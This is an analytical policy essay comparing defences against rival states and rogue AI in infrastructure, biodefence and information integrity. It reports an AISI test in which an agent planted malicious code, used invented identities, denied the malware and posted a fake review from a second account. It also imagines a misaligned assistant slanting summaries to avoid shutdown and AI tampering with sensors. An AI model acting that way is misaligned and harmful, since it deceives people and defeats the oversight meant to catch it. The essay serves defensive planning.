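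The number of software flaws found is a poor measure of how much safer a country has become. It would be more useful to know how many power stations and hospitals have installed the fixes and how long they took. A water utility may run a control system for decades and have few opportunities to take it offline. The utility might do better to separate such a system from other networks and keep its hand-operated valves than to wait for perfect software.

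OpenAI also recommends that organisations keep testing their systems with AI agents that try to break into them, because new gaps appear whenever engineers change something. This could catch a mistake on the day someone makes it. But it also means letting an AI attack a live system, and the July breach began with a test of how well AI could attack. A hospital that used such agents would need to be able to stop them and to make sure they couldn't go beyond their task.

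### Acting before the cause is known

On 12 November 2026, a large failure in the United States cut off email and other Microsoft 365 services for millions of people around the world. The next afternoon, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped all flights in the country from taking off, apart from emergency and military ones. Officials found no sign that either failure was an attack or that the two were connected, although the timing looked suspicious.

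The aviation problem began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern Time, when a flood of data hit the network carrying controllers' radio and radar information. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that the network received 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and that the instability affected 17 of the FAA's 22 main control centres for aircraft en route. The FAA stopped departures at 3.54 p.m. About 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radios and radar feeds still worked, so controllers were able to guide every aircraft down safely.

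L3Harris, the contractor that runs the network, blocked two sites that were producing the excess data. The FAA turned off a function on the routers at those sites and, as a precaution, on about 60 similar routers. Flights resumed at 8.15 p.m., less than five hours after the trouble began.

Nobody yet knew what had caused the nationwide ground stop. Reporters asked Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin that evening whether he could rule out a cyberattack or rogue AI. He said nothing was "completely certain", but he saw no "footprints" of an attack, according to Associated Press' *Trump administration blames 'overloaded' systems for ground stop*. The Signal's *Nationwide ground stop lifted after more than 5 hours* (2026) reported that the National Security Agency, which specialises in foreign communications and cybersecurity, was helping with the investigation.

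Almost three weeks later, the parties involved still disagreed about the cause. Airways' *Duffy Points to Arkansas Router Error in FAA Ground Stop* reports that on 2 December Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy blamed a misconfigured router in Arkansas and poor network monitoring. L3Harris had attributed the failure to an incompatibility between two types of router. IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt* quotes a statement from the manufacturer insisting that the routers "did not fail".

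The FAA could keep people safe without settling this argument. Stopping departures reduced the number of aircraft that controllers had to manage, and blocking the two sites stopped the flood of data. Both steps would also have been reasonable if a Chinese agency or a rogue AI had been responsible. Retaliating against China that Friday evening would have required knowing who or what was responsible, which nobody did, and it would have punished China wrongly, because the cause was a fault in Arkansas.

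A faulty router is easier to stop than an attacker, though, because it doesn't look for another way in after someone blocks it. OpenAI's agents did look for one after 5 July, and a government's hackers would too. The ground stop is therefore good evidence that people can make a system safe before they know what went wrong, but much weaker evidence that the first response would end a real attack.

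It also shows that being offline isn't enough. King's *Router In Arkansas Sparked FAA's Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026) reports that the air traffic network has no connection to the internet. This probably protects it from many hackers, but the flood came from inside. An AI already working on the network could have started one the same way, so the network also needs barriers between its own parts.

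Microsoft had such barriers, and they failed. As IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports, the trouble started in gateway servers, which direct traffic to services such as email. Some became overloaded and stopped responding, the others took over their traffic, and a separate fault let the problem spread between groups of servers that should have been isolated. The danger is easy to calculate. If a share f of the servers fails and the rest take on all their work, each remaining server has to carry

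1 / (1 − f)

times its normal load. With 14 per cent of the servers out of action, the load on the others rises by about 16 per cent. With half of them gone it doubles, and with 80 per cent gone it is five times the normal load. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage* reports that nearly 14 per cent of capacity was already offline when the trouble began, and that more than 80 per cent of the servers were unresponsive in less than two hours.

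An attacker could disable a few servers and let the backup arrangements overload the rest. Spare capacity helps prevent this, as does having servers turn away requests they can't handle.

Recovery took almost 24 hours. When engineers restarted the servers, waiting traffic overwhelmed them again, so the engineers had to bring them back in groups. A utility that has practised restarting one machine under light load might discover the same problem when a whole city tries to reconnect. Older methods kept some services going at a much lower capacity. Some British hospital staff used paper records, and police told people with urgent concerns to telephone. But hospitals cancelled some operations, and the outage disrupted urgent cancer referrals.

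Both failures came from maintenance. The FAA's contractor was replacing an old copper connection with fibre, and Microsoft had introduced its defect in July while fixing something else. A hardening programme that rushes thousands of repairs into power stations and hospitals could therefore cause the kind of outage it is meant to prevent. If one repair in 1,000 causes a serious failure, an operator that installs 50 a year has about a 5 per cent chance of at least one failure that year. With 200 repairs, the chance is about 18 per cent. Faster patching is still worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes, but operators need to test repairs under realistic conditions and be able to undo them.

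Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used less powerful machines and different patterns of traffic. Its usual tools for undoing a change could not quickly reverse one made months earlier. The age of a change would matter just as much after a deliberate attack. A utility that keeps its backups for a month could recover from an AI that broke in last weekend, but all of those backups might already contain an intruder that had been waiting for a year, whether a foreign government had put it there or an AI had written itself into the software.

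## Biodefence against states and against rogue AI

Biodefence means preventing disease outbreaks, detecting them and limiting the harm they do. It has to work early, because an infected person cannot be wiped and restored from a clean backup as a computer can. Much of it works even if nobody knows who started the outbreak. For example, a filter removes a virus from the air of a school whether the virus came from a foreign laboratory or a rogue AI. But a rival state and a rogue AI are deterred by different things, so they are likely to attack in different ways, and this affects which measures a country should buy first.

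### What each attacker has to fear

A government that develops disease as a weapon may infect its own people. In 1979 anthrax killed dozens of people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. According to the Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*, officials blamed contaminated meat, but investigators found that the cases lay in a line downwind of a military plant. Later investigations linked the outbreak to an accidental release from a weapons programme.

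A government also has to fear that its victim will identify it and retaliate. Let V be what the attack is worth to the government, B the harm the disease would do to its own side, a the chance that the victim identifies it and R the harm from retaliation. The attack is worth making only if

V > B + aR

If V is 50, B is 20 and R is 100, a chance of identification (a) above 30 per cent would deter the government. The government could lower B by choosing a disease that does not spread far or by protecting its own population first, and it could lower a by making the outbreak look natural. The most likely attack from a state is therefore limited or deniable, and the most useful protections are good local hospitals and the ability to trace an outbreak to its source.

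That ability is still weak. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, an American expert panel, considers the country not fully ready to identify who is behind the next biological attack, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*. During Covid, American intelligence agencies publicly disagreed about whether the disease had a natural origin.

A rogue AI can't catch a disease, but B isn't zero for it while it needs people to keep power stations running, make computer chips and repair machines. Even automated laboratories depend on people so far. Hindustan Times describes a project in which OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to a laboratory that tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein, and people still had to keep the laboratory running. A pandemic that stopped industry would harm an AI in this position,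 so it might prefer a small outbreak, or the threat of one. Small attacks can be very disruptive. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected 22 people in the United States and killed five, but 32,000 people took preventive antibiotics, and decontaminating postal buildings cost over $200 million.

If robots could do all this work, B would fall towards zero and the AI would have no reason to limit the spread. The threat of retaliation would do little to deter it, because people would try to shut down a rogue AI anyway. The AI might even gain if the victim blamed a foreign government and started a war. A country preparing for a rogue AI therefore has to be slower to retaliate, and has to plan for a worse disease, releases in many places at once and an attacker that doesn't stop when a war ends.

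### Deterrence by resilience

*Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026), from Harvard's Belfer Center, makes the fullest recent case for using biodefence to deter hostile governments and other human attackers. It argues that AI, cheaper DNA synthesis and laboratory automation are giving more people abilities that once required a state programme. It recommends that the United States reduce its adversaries' confidence that a biological attack would succeed, spread widely or bring a strategic advantage. It considers deterrence by denial and by punishment increasingly insufficient, but its alternative combines much of both, since quick treatment makes an attack less likely to succeed and identifying the attacker makes punishment possible.

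The plan covers everything from preventing an attack to recovering from one. It includes a national system for detecting new diseases, with a trust fund that would release emergency money automatically. In her summary of the report, Sherwood-Randall also recommends the capacity to produce protective equipment, tests and vaccines quickly. Biotechnology companies would join a reserve modelled on the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, through which US airlines provide aircraft to the military in emergencies.

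Most of these measures would help just as much if a rogue AI started the outbreak. Emergency vaccine production, for example, works regardless of the attacker's motives. Tracing the source would be less useful. It could help investigators find the laboratory or suppliers the AI had used, but there would be no government to punish. Sherwood-Randall recommends making more medicines at home to reduce dependence on China. China might withhold medicines in a conflict, but its factories might also close in a pandemic that nobody there had started, so domestic production would help against a rogue AI too.

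The report's main recommendations are about misuse of AI by people or governments, but some would also restrict an AI acting alone. These would extend safety rules to cloud laboratories, where customers order experiments over the internet, and regulate the most capable autonomous laboratories. A rogue AI might have to get past those rules, which a foreign government with its own laboratories could ignore.

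### Which defences depend on the attacker

The table sorts the main biodefences by the diseases they work against and by the attacker.

| Measure | Works against | Rival state | Rogue AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean indoor air | Diseases that spread through shared air | Useful | Useful if the AI cannot switch it off |
| Masks and other protective equipment | Most diseases, if people use it in time | Useful | Useful, but may have to last longer |
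| Broad pathogen detection | Known and new diseases | Useful | Useful if the AI cannot alter the results |
| Vaccine stockpiles | Listed diseases | Little use if the state chooses another | Little use if the AI chooses another |
| Broad-spectrum vaccines | A family of viruses | Useful within that family | Useful within that family |
| DNA synthesis screening | Recognised sequences, where suppliers comply | Little use, since a state can make its own DNA | Useful if the AI has to buy DNA |
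| Tracing the source | Any deliberate outbreak | Useful as a deterrent | Useful mainly for finding how the AI did it |

Cleaning indoor air works even before anyone knows there is an outbreak. People wear masks only after a warning, which may come too late if a disease spreads without symptoms. However, air cleaning does not protect food, water or crops.

Metagenomic monitoring can provide the warning. It reads all the genetic material in a sample, such as city sewage, so it can detect a pathogen nobody has seen before, whereas ordinary tests look for a disease that doctors already suspect. Another paper from the Belfer Center finds that public health systems often identify a threat only after it has begun to spread. If each case leads to three more, finding an outbreak two rounds of infection earlier means a ninth as many new cases to deal with.

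A vaccine stockpile works quickly and reliably against the diseases it covers, but an attacker who knows which diseases those are can choose a different one. Broad-spectrum vaccines would leave fewer gaps. The biosecurity researcher Richard Moulange told Robert Wiblin, in an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in January 2026, that several vaccines against whole families of viruses were in the later phases of clinical trials. He proposes giving such vaccines in advance to armed forces and essential workers. A government worried about rogue AI should count the staff of data centres and telephone exchanges as essential workers, since they may be the ones who have to switch the AI off.

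An AI that has access to the defences can undermine them. If a city's AI controls the ventilation in its offices, it could turn off the air cleaners, and if it analyses the sewage samples, it could falsely report that they are clean. A simple switch on each air cleaner would prevent the AI from turning it off. Having a second laboratory test some of the same samples with separate software would make false reports harder to hide.

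### Whether an outbreak grows

The value of combining measures shows up in the number of people whom each infected person goes on to infect. Suppose that this number is 3. Cleaner air cuts transmission by 60 per cent, and masks cut what remains by 30 per cent, which gives

3 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.84

Each round of infection is now smaller than the last. If 1,000 people are infected at the start, about 175 are newly infected in the tenth round. Neither measure would be enough alone, since each infected person would still infect an average of 1.2 others with only air cleaning and 2.1 with only masks.

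A more contagious disease overwhelms the same defences. If each person would otherwise infect 8 others, the result is

8 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.24

and the outbreak grows. Together the two measures can stop a disease only if each person would otherwise infect fewer than about 3.6 others. To stop the more contagious disease with the same air cleaning, masks would have to cut the remaining transmission by about 69 per cent, which means better masks and more people wearing them properly.

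The measures gain time even when the outbreak grows. Starting from one case, the more contagious disease would pass a million new cases in the seventh round without defences and in the eighteenth round with them. If a round takes a week, doctors have eleven more weeks to develop a treatment. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who ran the biosecurity programme at the funder Open Philanthropy when 80,000 Hours interviewed him, thinks some countermeasures could be surprisingly affordable, at least as a way to gain time for more expensive ones. His team believes its plan could cut the worst biological risks by at least half.

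The calculation is optimistic in assuming that air cleaning and masks work everywhere. Suppose that a fifth of infections happen at home, where people have no air cleaner and don't wear masks. For the first disease, the number becomes

3 × (0.8 × 0.28 + 0.2) = 1.27

and the outbreak grows again. A programme that fits air cleaners in every school and office could fail because it left out bedrooms.

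The attacker also decides how many people are infected at the start. When the reproduction number is 0.84, each initial infection leads to about six cases in total, including itself. A thousand initial infections would cause about 6,250 cases, and a million would cause more than six million. Defences that contain a small release may therefore fail to keep hospitals from being overwhelmed after a large, coordinated one, whether a government or an AI carried it out.

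### Screening DNA orders

Many laboratories order synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Screening means that the supplier checks the order for dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. It is more useful against terrorists and against an AI that has to buy what it needs than against a state with its own biological programme, which can probably make DNA itself.

The United States tightened its rules on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that researchers with federal life-science funding will have to use certified suppliers, which must screen orders, verify customers and report suspicious requests. New machines that make DNA in a laboratory will have to refuse any job that an approved screening system has not authorised. This could stop an AI that had taken over a machine, unless the AI could also bypass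 this check.

The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and doesn't cover private laboratories or suppliers that serve only private customers. Two bills in Congress could extend screening to the whole market. Wang Fang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese news article on the policy, that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University is also worried about the many older machines already in use. The rules apply only to new machines, and manufacturers are encouraged but not required to buy back old ones. Gronvall considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic.

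In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set compliance targets for 2030. They want more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose exactly 80 per cent of suppliers screen and 90 per cent of those catch a dangerous order. Then 72 in 100 suppliers would stop it and 28 would not. If every refusal led to an investigation that ended the attempt, an attacker choosing suppliers at random would succeed 28 per cent of the time. If only one refusal in ten led to one, an attacker who kept trying would succeed about 80 per cent of the time. The requirement to report suspicious orders may therefore matter as much as the screening.

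Other countries also have to take part. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand, and suggests that foreign suppliers might adopt screening to keep access to the American market. Moulange cites an analysis by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, where he then worked, which found that mandatory screening would be worth its cost even if only the United Kingdom required it.

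Screening software also needs constant updating. In October 2025 researchers reported that it could miss some AI-redesigned sequences, although they did not show that the designs would be dangerous. Screening companies issued fixes before the study appeared, according to Hindustan Times. A more capable AI may find the next gap before defenders do, and each fix works only once suppliers install it.

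### How much AI helps in the laboratory

The urgency of biodefence depends partly on how much AI helps an attacker. The largest public trial so far, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), found little benefit for beginners. In it, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience had eight weeks to complete tasks that together modelled the production of a virus. About half could use the internet and leading AI models without their usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2 per cent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent).

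So few people succeeded that the trial would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting an effect even if AI had doubled the odds of success. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Participants with AI also tended to get further before they failed. No participant had to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or carry out the whole process, so the trial did not test whether a beginner could do all of this alone.

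The models are also out of date. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the participants' conversations and found that the mid-2025 models made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. It concludes that a new trial could find a larger effect. A lack of manual skill may therefore explain less of the low success rate than it first seemed.

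AI already makes a large difference to biology work done on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as beginners with only the internet. The AI alone often did better than beginners using it. This matters for rogue AI, which wouldn't need a beginner to prompt it but would still need someone or something to do the physical work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests that AI may help much more with digital analysis than with physical experiments.

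Moulange thinks researchers have paid too much attention to beginners. He expects AI to help most in the middle, where people have real skill but not enough to succeed alone. Suppose that the chance of success follows an S-shaped curve,

p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

where x is the attacker's ability, and that AI adds 1 to x. A beginner's chance might rise from 2 to 5 per cent, a skilled group's from 38 to 62 per cent and a state programme's from 95 to 98 per cent. A trial on beginners would miss most of the danger. But for a much more difficult project, even a state could be in the middle of the curve.

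Anthropic's tests give some support to this view. Moulange describes studies in which biologists with doctorates attempted weapons-relevant tasks with help from Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet helped them little, Claude 4 Opus helped them meaningfully, and with Claude 4.5 Opus they nearly reached the threshold that Anthropic had set in advance as critical. However, Anthropic was testing its own products, and there is no comparable public laboratory trial of beginners using 2026 models.

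Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reports on a RAND study that describes the risk as potentially catastrophic but manageable and proposes nine strategies against a range of attackers.

### Whether biodefence would weaken a rogue AI

Wiblin told Moulange that some people who worry about misaligned AI think biodefence would be useless against an AI able to take over, because it could so easily make many different pandemic viruses. Moulange replied that even a superintelligence would need DNA, a laboratory, sophisticated equipment and people who could use it. He added that if it had to order the DNA, as a terrorist group would, screening could stop it, and suppliers could use slightly older AI models to help judge whether an order was dangerous.

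Moulange accepts that an AI might deceive scientists into helping. Many people in the Soviet weapons programme believed they were working on vaccines. An AI might also gain resources comparable to a state's through a pharmaceutical company that used it for drug research. Screening would then be much less effective, and the company would have to keep the AI from using its laboratories unsupervised. Moulange thinks the problem is solvable, but solving it requires companies to give up some of the speed that made them want the AI.

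Wiblin argued that each defence makes an attack less promising for an AI, which may then be less interested in going rogue at all. Biodefence could also give some protection against an AI that wanted to control people without killing them all, such as the one the Existential Risk Observatory imagines, which kills one per cent of humanity to frighten the rest. Threatening to release a disease would give such an AI less power over a country that could keep its hospitals open and its power stations staffed during an outbreak.

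A capable attacker could respond to better biodefences by switching to another kind of attack. Suppose an attacker picks the method with the greatest expected harm. A biological attack has a 50 per cent chance of causing 100 units of harm, and an attack on the power grid has an 80 per cent chance of causing 30. The expected harms are 50 and 24, so the attacker chooses the biological attack. If better defences cut that attack's chance of success to 10 per cent, its expected harm falls to 10, and the attacker switches to the grid. The defences have then roughly halved the expected harm, from 50 to 24, rather than cutting it to 10.

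The gain from biodefence almost disappears if another method is nearly as deadly. In Vermeer's study of extinction, disease was a more plausible route than nuclear war, so blocking that route might leave an AI with slower or less destructive options. A far superhuman AI might find a method nobody has considered, and Wiblin concedes that biodefence could then be futile.

Biodefence also matters for longer if AI improves slowly. *AI will make biological extinction risks worse before it makes them better* argues that the biological danger from AI is lowest when the danger of an AI takeover is highest. If AI goes quickly from speeding up biological research to controlling everything, people have little time to misuse it. If progress is slow, AI makes pandemics more likely well before it can reliably prevent them. During those years, the same air filters would help protect against attacks by governments,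 terrorists and moderately capable rogue AIs, and there would be time to install them in more buildings.

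## Safeguards against foreign influence and against manipulation by AI

Epistemic safeguards protect people's ability to form accurate beliefs and resist manipulation. Some of them carry over from a rival state's AI to a misaligned one, but several of the best-known ones don't. An air filter removes a virus no matter who released it, but protections against manipulation often begin by identifying the source. If a Russian agency is secretly behind a video, exposing the agency may be enough to discredit the video. Exposure doesn't help when an AI misleads people who already know what it is and chose to use it.

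### A public campaign and a private adviser

On 20 October 2026, two weeks before the US midterm elections, an account on X posted two fake videos about a Democratic candidate for the Senate. KPBS's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026) describes how they spread. Researchers traced the videos to a Russian operation they call Storm-1516, which films actors and uses AI to swap their faces. Fifteen suspected bots shared the post immediately, although the account was new and had few followers. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves, and others posted it in replies to politicians and journalists.

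One of the videos had about 857,000 views within 24 hours. By late the next day, X had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had taken their posts down. To keep the audience small, a safeguard would have had to act in the 12 hours before the large accounts posted it. X had flagged that the original account might be hiding its location, but people who saw the video in someone else's post would probably not have seen the flag.

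Private manipulation can look like ordinary office work. Suppose a civil servant is deciding whether every data centre should have a manual cut-off. She asks her AI assistant, which a domestic company made and her ministry approved, to summarise 400 responses to a public consultation. If the assistant is misaligned and acts to avoid being shut down, it could give the industry's objections in full and shorten the engineers' case for the cut-off. Every sentence in the summary might still be true. There is no fake account to suspend, so a safeguard has to come between the summary and her decision, such as having a colleague read some of the original responses.

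Concern about this kind of influence is growing as more people use AI. An assistant already has the audience that a foreign campaign would have to find. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 700 million people use ChatGPT every week, and researchers have shifted some of their attention from mass broadcasting to subtler manipulation. One example is sycophancy, in which an AI tells users what they want to hear.

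States can exploit the trust between people who know each other too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions operators who cloned a real activist's account and used it to chat with his contacts inside Iran. A rogue AI could also run fake accounts in public. Defenders therefore need to know whether an attacker is using public accounts or private conversations, as well as who the attacker is.

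### What states have done with AI

Anthropic describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models, and most of their content attracted little or no genuine interest. A French advertising agency, LKM Company, ran about 70 fake news sites and more than 250 commenting accounts. It published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages, but few real people responded. Anthropic could not tell who had paid for the campaign.

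AI made writing easier for a Russian operation in the Central African Republic, but the operation reached far more people because it had a radio station. A Russian speaker in the capital, Bangui, used Claude to write material for Radio Lengo Songo, which broadcast it daily as if it were local journalism. When the operator asked Claude to name real people as militants so that security forces would act against them, Claude refused, and the operator turned to anonymous sources instead.

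OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes another Russian campaign, which tried to build a reputation for the International Burke Institute, a supposed group of experts based in Israel whose "sovereignty index" favoured Russia. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. The operators used ChatGPT to promote the institute on social media, where most posts had few views, though some related Telegram channels had 10,000 to 20,000 followers.

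China's operations have included attempts to discredit foreign leaders. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help a user associated with Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a network, probably from China, that campaigned against the construction of data centres in the United States. An AI seeking more computing power would presumably argue for building them. A ministry that watched only for the Chinese position could therefore miss an AI assistant that was promoting data centres.

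After the midterms, US intelligence agencies judged that foreign efforts to sway voters had been minimal overall, according to CNA's *Why AI ads and foreign meddling did not seem to sway the US midterm elections*. One political scientist warned that some attempts might not have come to light. The Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, found close to 300 AI-generated ads, mostly from Republican sponsors, with total spending of over $187 million. Safeguards against foreign influence would not have affected these ads, because Americans paid for them openly.

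### Safeguards that depend on the source

Investigators expose a foreign campaign by collecting clues about who runs it. For example, an article on the institute's website called Germany's "traffic-light coalition" the "Svetofor coalition". *Svetofor* is Russian for "traffic light", so the article was probably a machine translation. Such clues become rarer as AI translation improves. The operators in the OpenAI case had also asked ChatGPT to remove signs that they were Russian.

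Platforms look for accounts that act together and remove them as a group. Anthropic noticed that the French agency's sites had published nearly identical articles within three minutes of one another. A rogue AI running fake accounts might also post similar material at nearly the same time, so removal could work against it too. But removal wouldn't work against the civil servant's assistant, because it doesn't use a network of accounts.

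AI companies can sometimes act before a campaign begins, because its operators ask the companies' models for plans and drafts. However, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some operators use different models for different parts of the work, so those banned by one company may simply switch to another. If an operator downloads a model and runs it privately, no company can monitor its use.

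Sanctions work poorly when a private agency hides who hired it. They make little sense against a misaligned assistant, because the government would be sanctioning the company whose product it uses, and the assistant may have deceived that company too.

### How persuasive AI is

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations. They first reported results in June 2026, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. In three of the four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

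The researchers gave the humans several advantages. Most groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 elite debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid for about eight hours of research. The canvassers, from a British fundraising firm, had typically held about 10,000 such conversations. The table shows how far each group moved opinion compared with the control, and how much further AI moved it.

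| Human persuaders | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

Among participants who began by opposing the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person.

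In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back after practicing for eight hours with a coaching tool. The tool let them argue against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. The AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

The AI's lead over the coached debaters disappeared only when the researchers made it write at human length and speed. Its messages normally averaged 294 words and came almost instantly. When the researchers limited them to about 55 words and delayed them by about 92 seconds, the AI made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The number of claims a group made predicted how persuasive it was better than the number of accurate claims did.

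The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, a charity the canvassers' firm had raised money for for years. Compared with the control, the canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and the AI by 21.3 pence.

When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which they could not distinguish from zero. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

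The participants were paid to talk to an unfamiliar AI, and few voters would give a foreign campaign 14 minutes of attention. This may explain why AI can be very persuasive in an experiment while the campaigns that use it achieve little. People already spend that long with their AI assistants, but the experiment didn't test assistants that people trust. Trust could make an assistant more persuasive, or it could make it easier for users to notice when the assistant says something out of character.

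A ministry could limit its AI assistants to short answers when officials ask for advice on a contested decision. This safeguard does not depend on knowing who controls the AI. However, it would also remove useful information, and an AI as persuasive as a coached debating champion could still do harm.

### Safeguards that depend less on the source

Some safeguards check a message, account or decision without first identifying the attacker. The table compares them with the three that depend more on who the attacker is.

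| Safeguard | Against a foreign public campaign | Against a trusted AI in private |
|---|---|---|
| Exposing foreign origin | Useful if people hear in time | Little use if the AI was made at home |
| Removing account networks | Useful, but often late | Little use, since it needs no accounts |
| Sanctions | Sometimes useful | Little use |
| Proof of a file's origin | Useful against altered files | Useful for checking quotations, but not omissions |
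| Identity checks | Useful against bots, less so against paid supporters | Useful only if the AI invents outside supporters |
| Crowd-sourced corrections | Useful if they appear quickly | Little use, since nobody else sees the conversation |
| Media literacy | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful if users check the originals |
| Approval by several people | Little use, since each voter decides alone | Useful if the approvers have separate information |

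A safeguard against foreign influence may not protect against manipulation by AI, even if it works regardless of who the attacker is. Crowd-sourced corrections, for example, work equally well on a false post from Russia and one from a rogue AI, but they require other people to see the post, so they don't help when an AI manipulates someone in a private conversation.

#### Files, readers and labels

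A camera can prove where a photograph came from by computing a short fingerprint of the file and signing it with a secret key stored in the device. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If someone swaps a face in the picture, the fingerprint changes and the signature no longer matches. Storm-1516's face-swapped videos would fail this test, but so would the many genuine videos that nobody signed. A camera would also sign a staged scene with real actors, because the signature proves only what the camera recorded.

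Media literacy means teaching people to judge sources and claims for themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues give reason to doubt that unaided judgement is enough. Participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05, where 1 would be a perfect match). They also felt they had learned about as much from false claims as from true ones. Nobody had trained the participants to check claims, so these results don't show that training fails. They do suggest that training should teach people to look claims up rather than rely on a sense that something is wrong.

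Labelling messages as AI-generated may not help much either. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which such labels did not make messages less persuasive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that researchers have a limited understanding of how AI manipulation works and need to study it in more realistic conditions.

#### A reviewer who did not exist

An AI tried to manipulate real people during a UK AI Security Institute (AISI) test that went wrong in July 2026. According to its *Incident Report* (2026), AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on seven models, after deliberately giving the agents internet access and switching off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them.

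In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. The agent appears to have wrongly believed that the project was connected to its task, according to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026). The agent proposed the code under one account and emailed both maintainers under invented names. When another user warned publicly that the code was malware, the agent denied it. It then posted from a second account it had created, claiming to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. It had planned to wait a few minutes before posting this so that the review would look independent.

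A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. The user who suspected malware had opened the code in an isolated environment, so the agent gained only brief access to that environment. These precautions would have worked just as well if a Chinese agency had written the code. But AISI says the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases and depended on human vigilance. It is also unsure when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

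The fake reviewer shows how an AI can defeat a rule that requires two people to approve a change, if the project counts accounts instead of people. An identity check could have blocked the second account or made it harder to create. Choosing the reviewer before anyone proposes the code would also help, so that a helpful stranger can't volunteer. As with the approvers at the reservoir, extra people add little protection if they all rely on the same information.

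Identity checks may work better against a rogue AI than against a state. A government can issue genuine passports in false names and pay real people to spread its messages, as Russian operations do with influencers. A rogue AI would have to buy, steal or borrow an identity, and anyone it asked for help might report it.

### An assistant that misleads slightly and often

The civil servant's AI assistant is unlikely to try to change her mind in one conversation, because suddenly arguing for data centres would make her suspicious. It could instead slant an occasional sentence over many years.

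Voters are starting to use AI in a similar way. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which only 1 per cent called AI their most credible source of election information, but one in five planned to use it to research a race, and twice as many had already received election details in an AI search summary. El Financiero's *Elecciones intermedias en EU* (2026) reports a concern that rival states will manipulate chatbots to make their disinformation look more legitimate. A domestic assistant could then mislead voters with foreign propaganda even if the model isn't misaligned and nobody at the company intends it.

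Small effects can add up if they fade slowly. Suppose that the assistant shifts the civil servant's view by s points each week, and that a fraction k of the accumulated shift survives until the next week. Over a long period, the total shift approaches

s / (1 − k)

If the fading that Hackenburg and colleagues measured happened at a steady rate over ten months, k would be about 0.957. A nudge of half a point a week would then add up to nearly 12 points, close to the immediate effect of a full conversation with AI in the experiments. This shift would last as long as the nudges continued.

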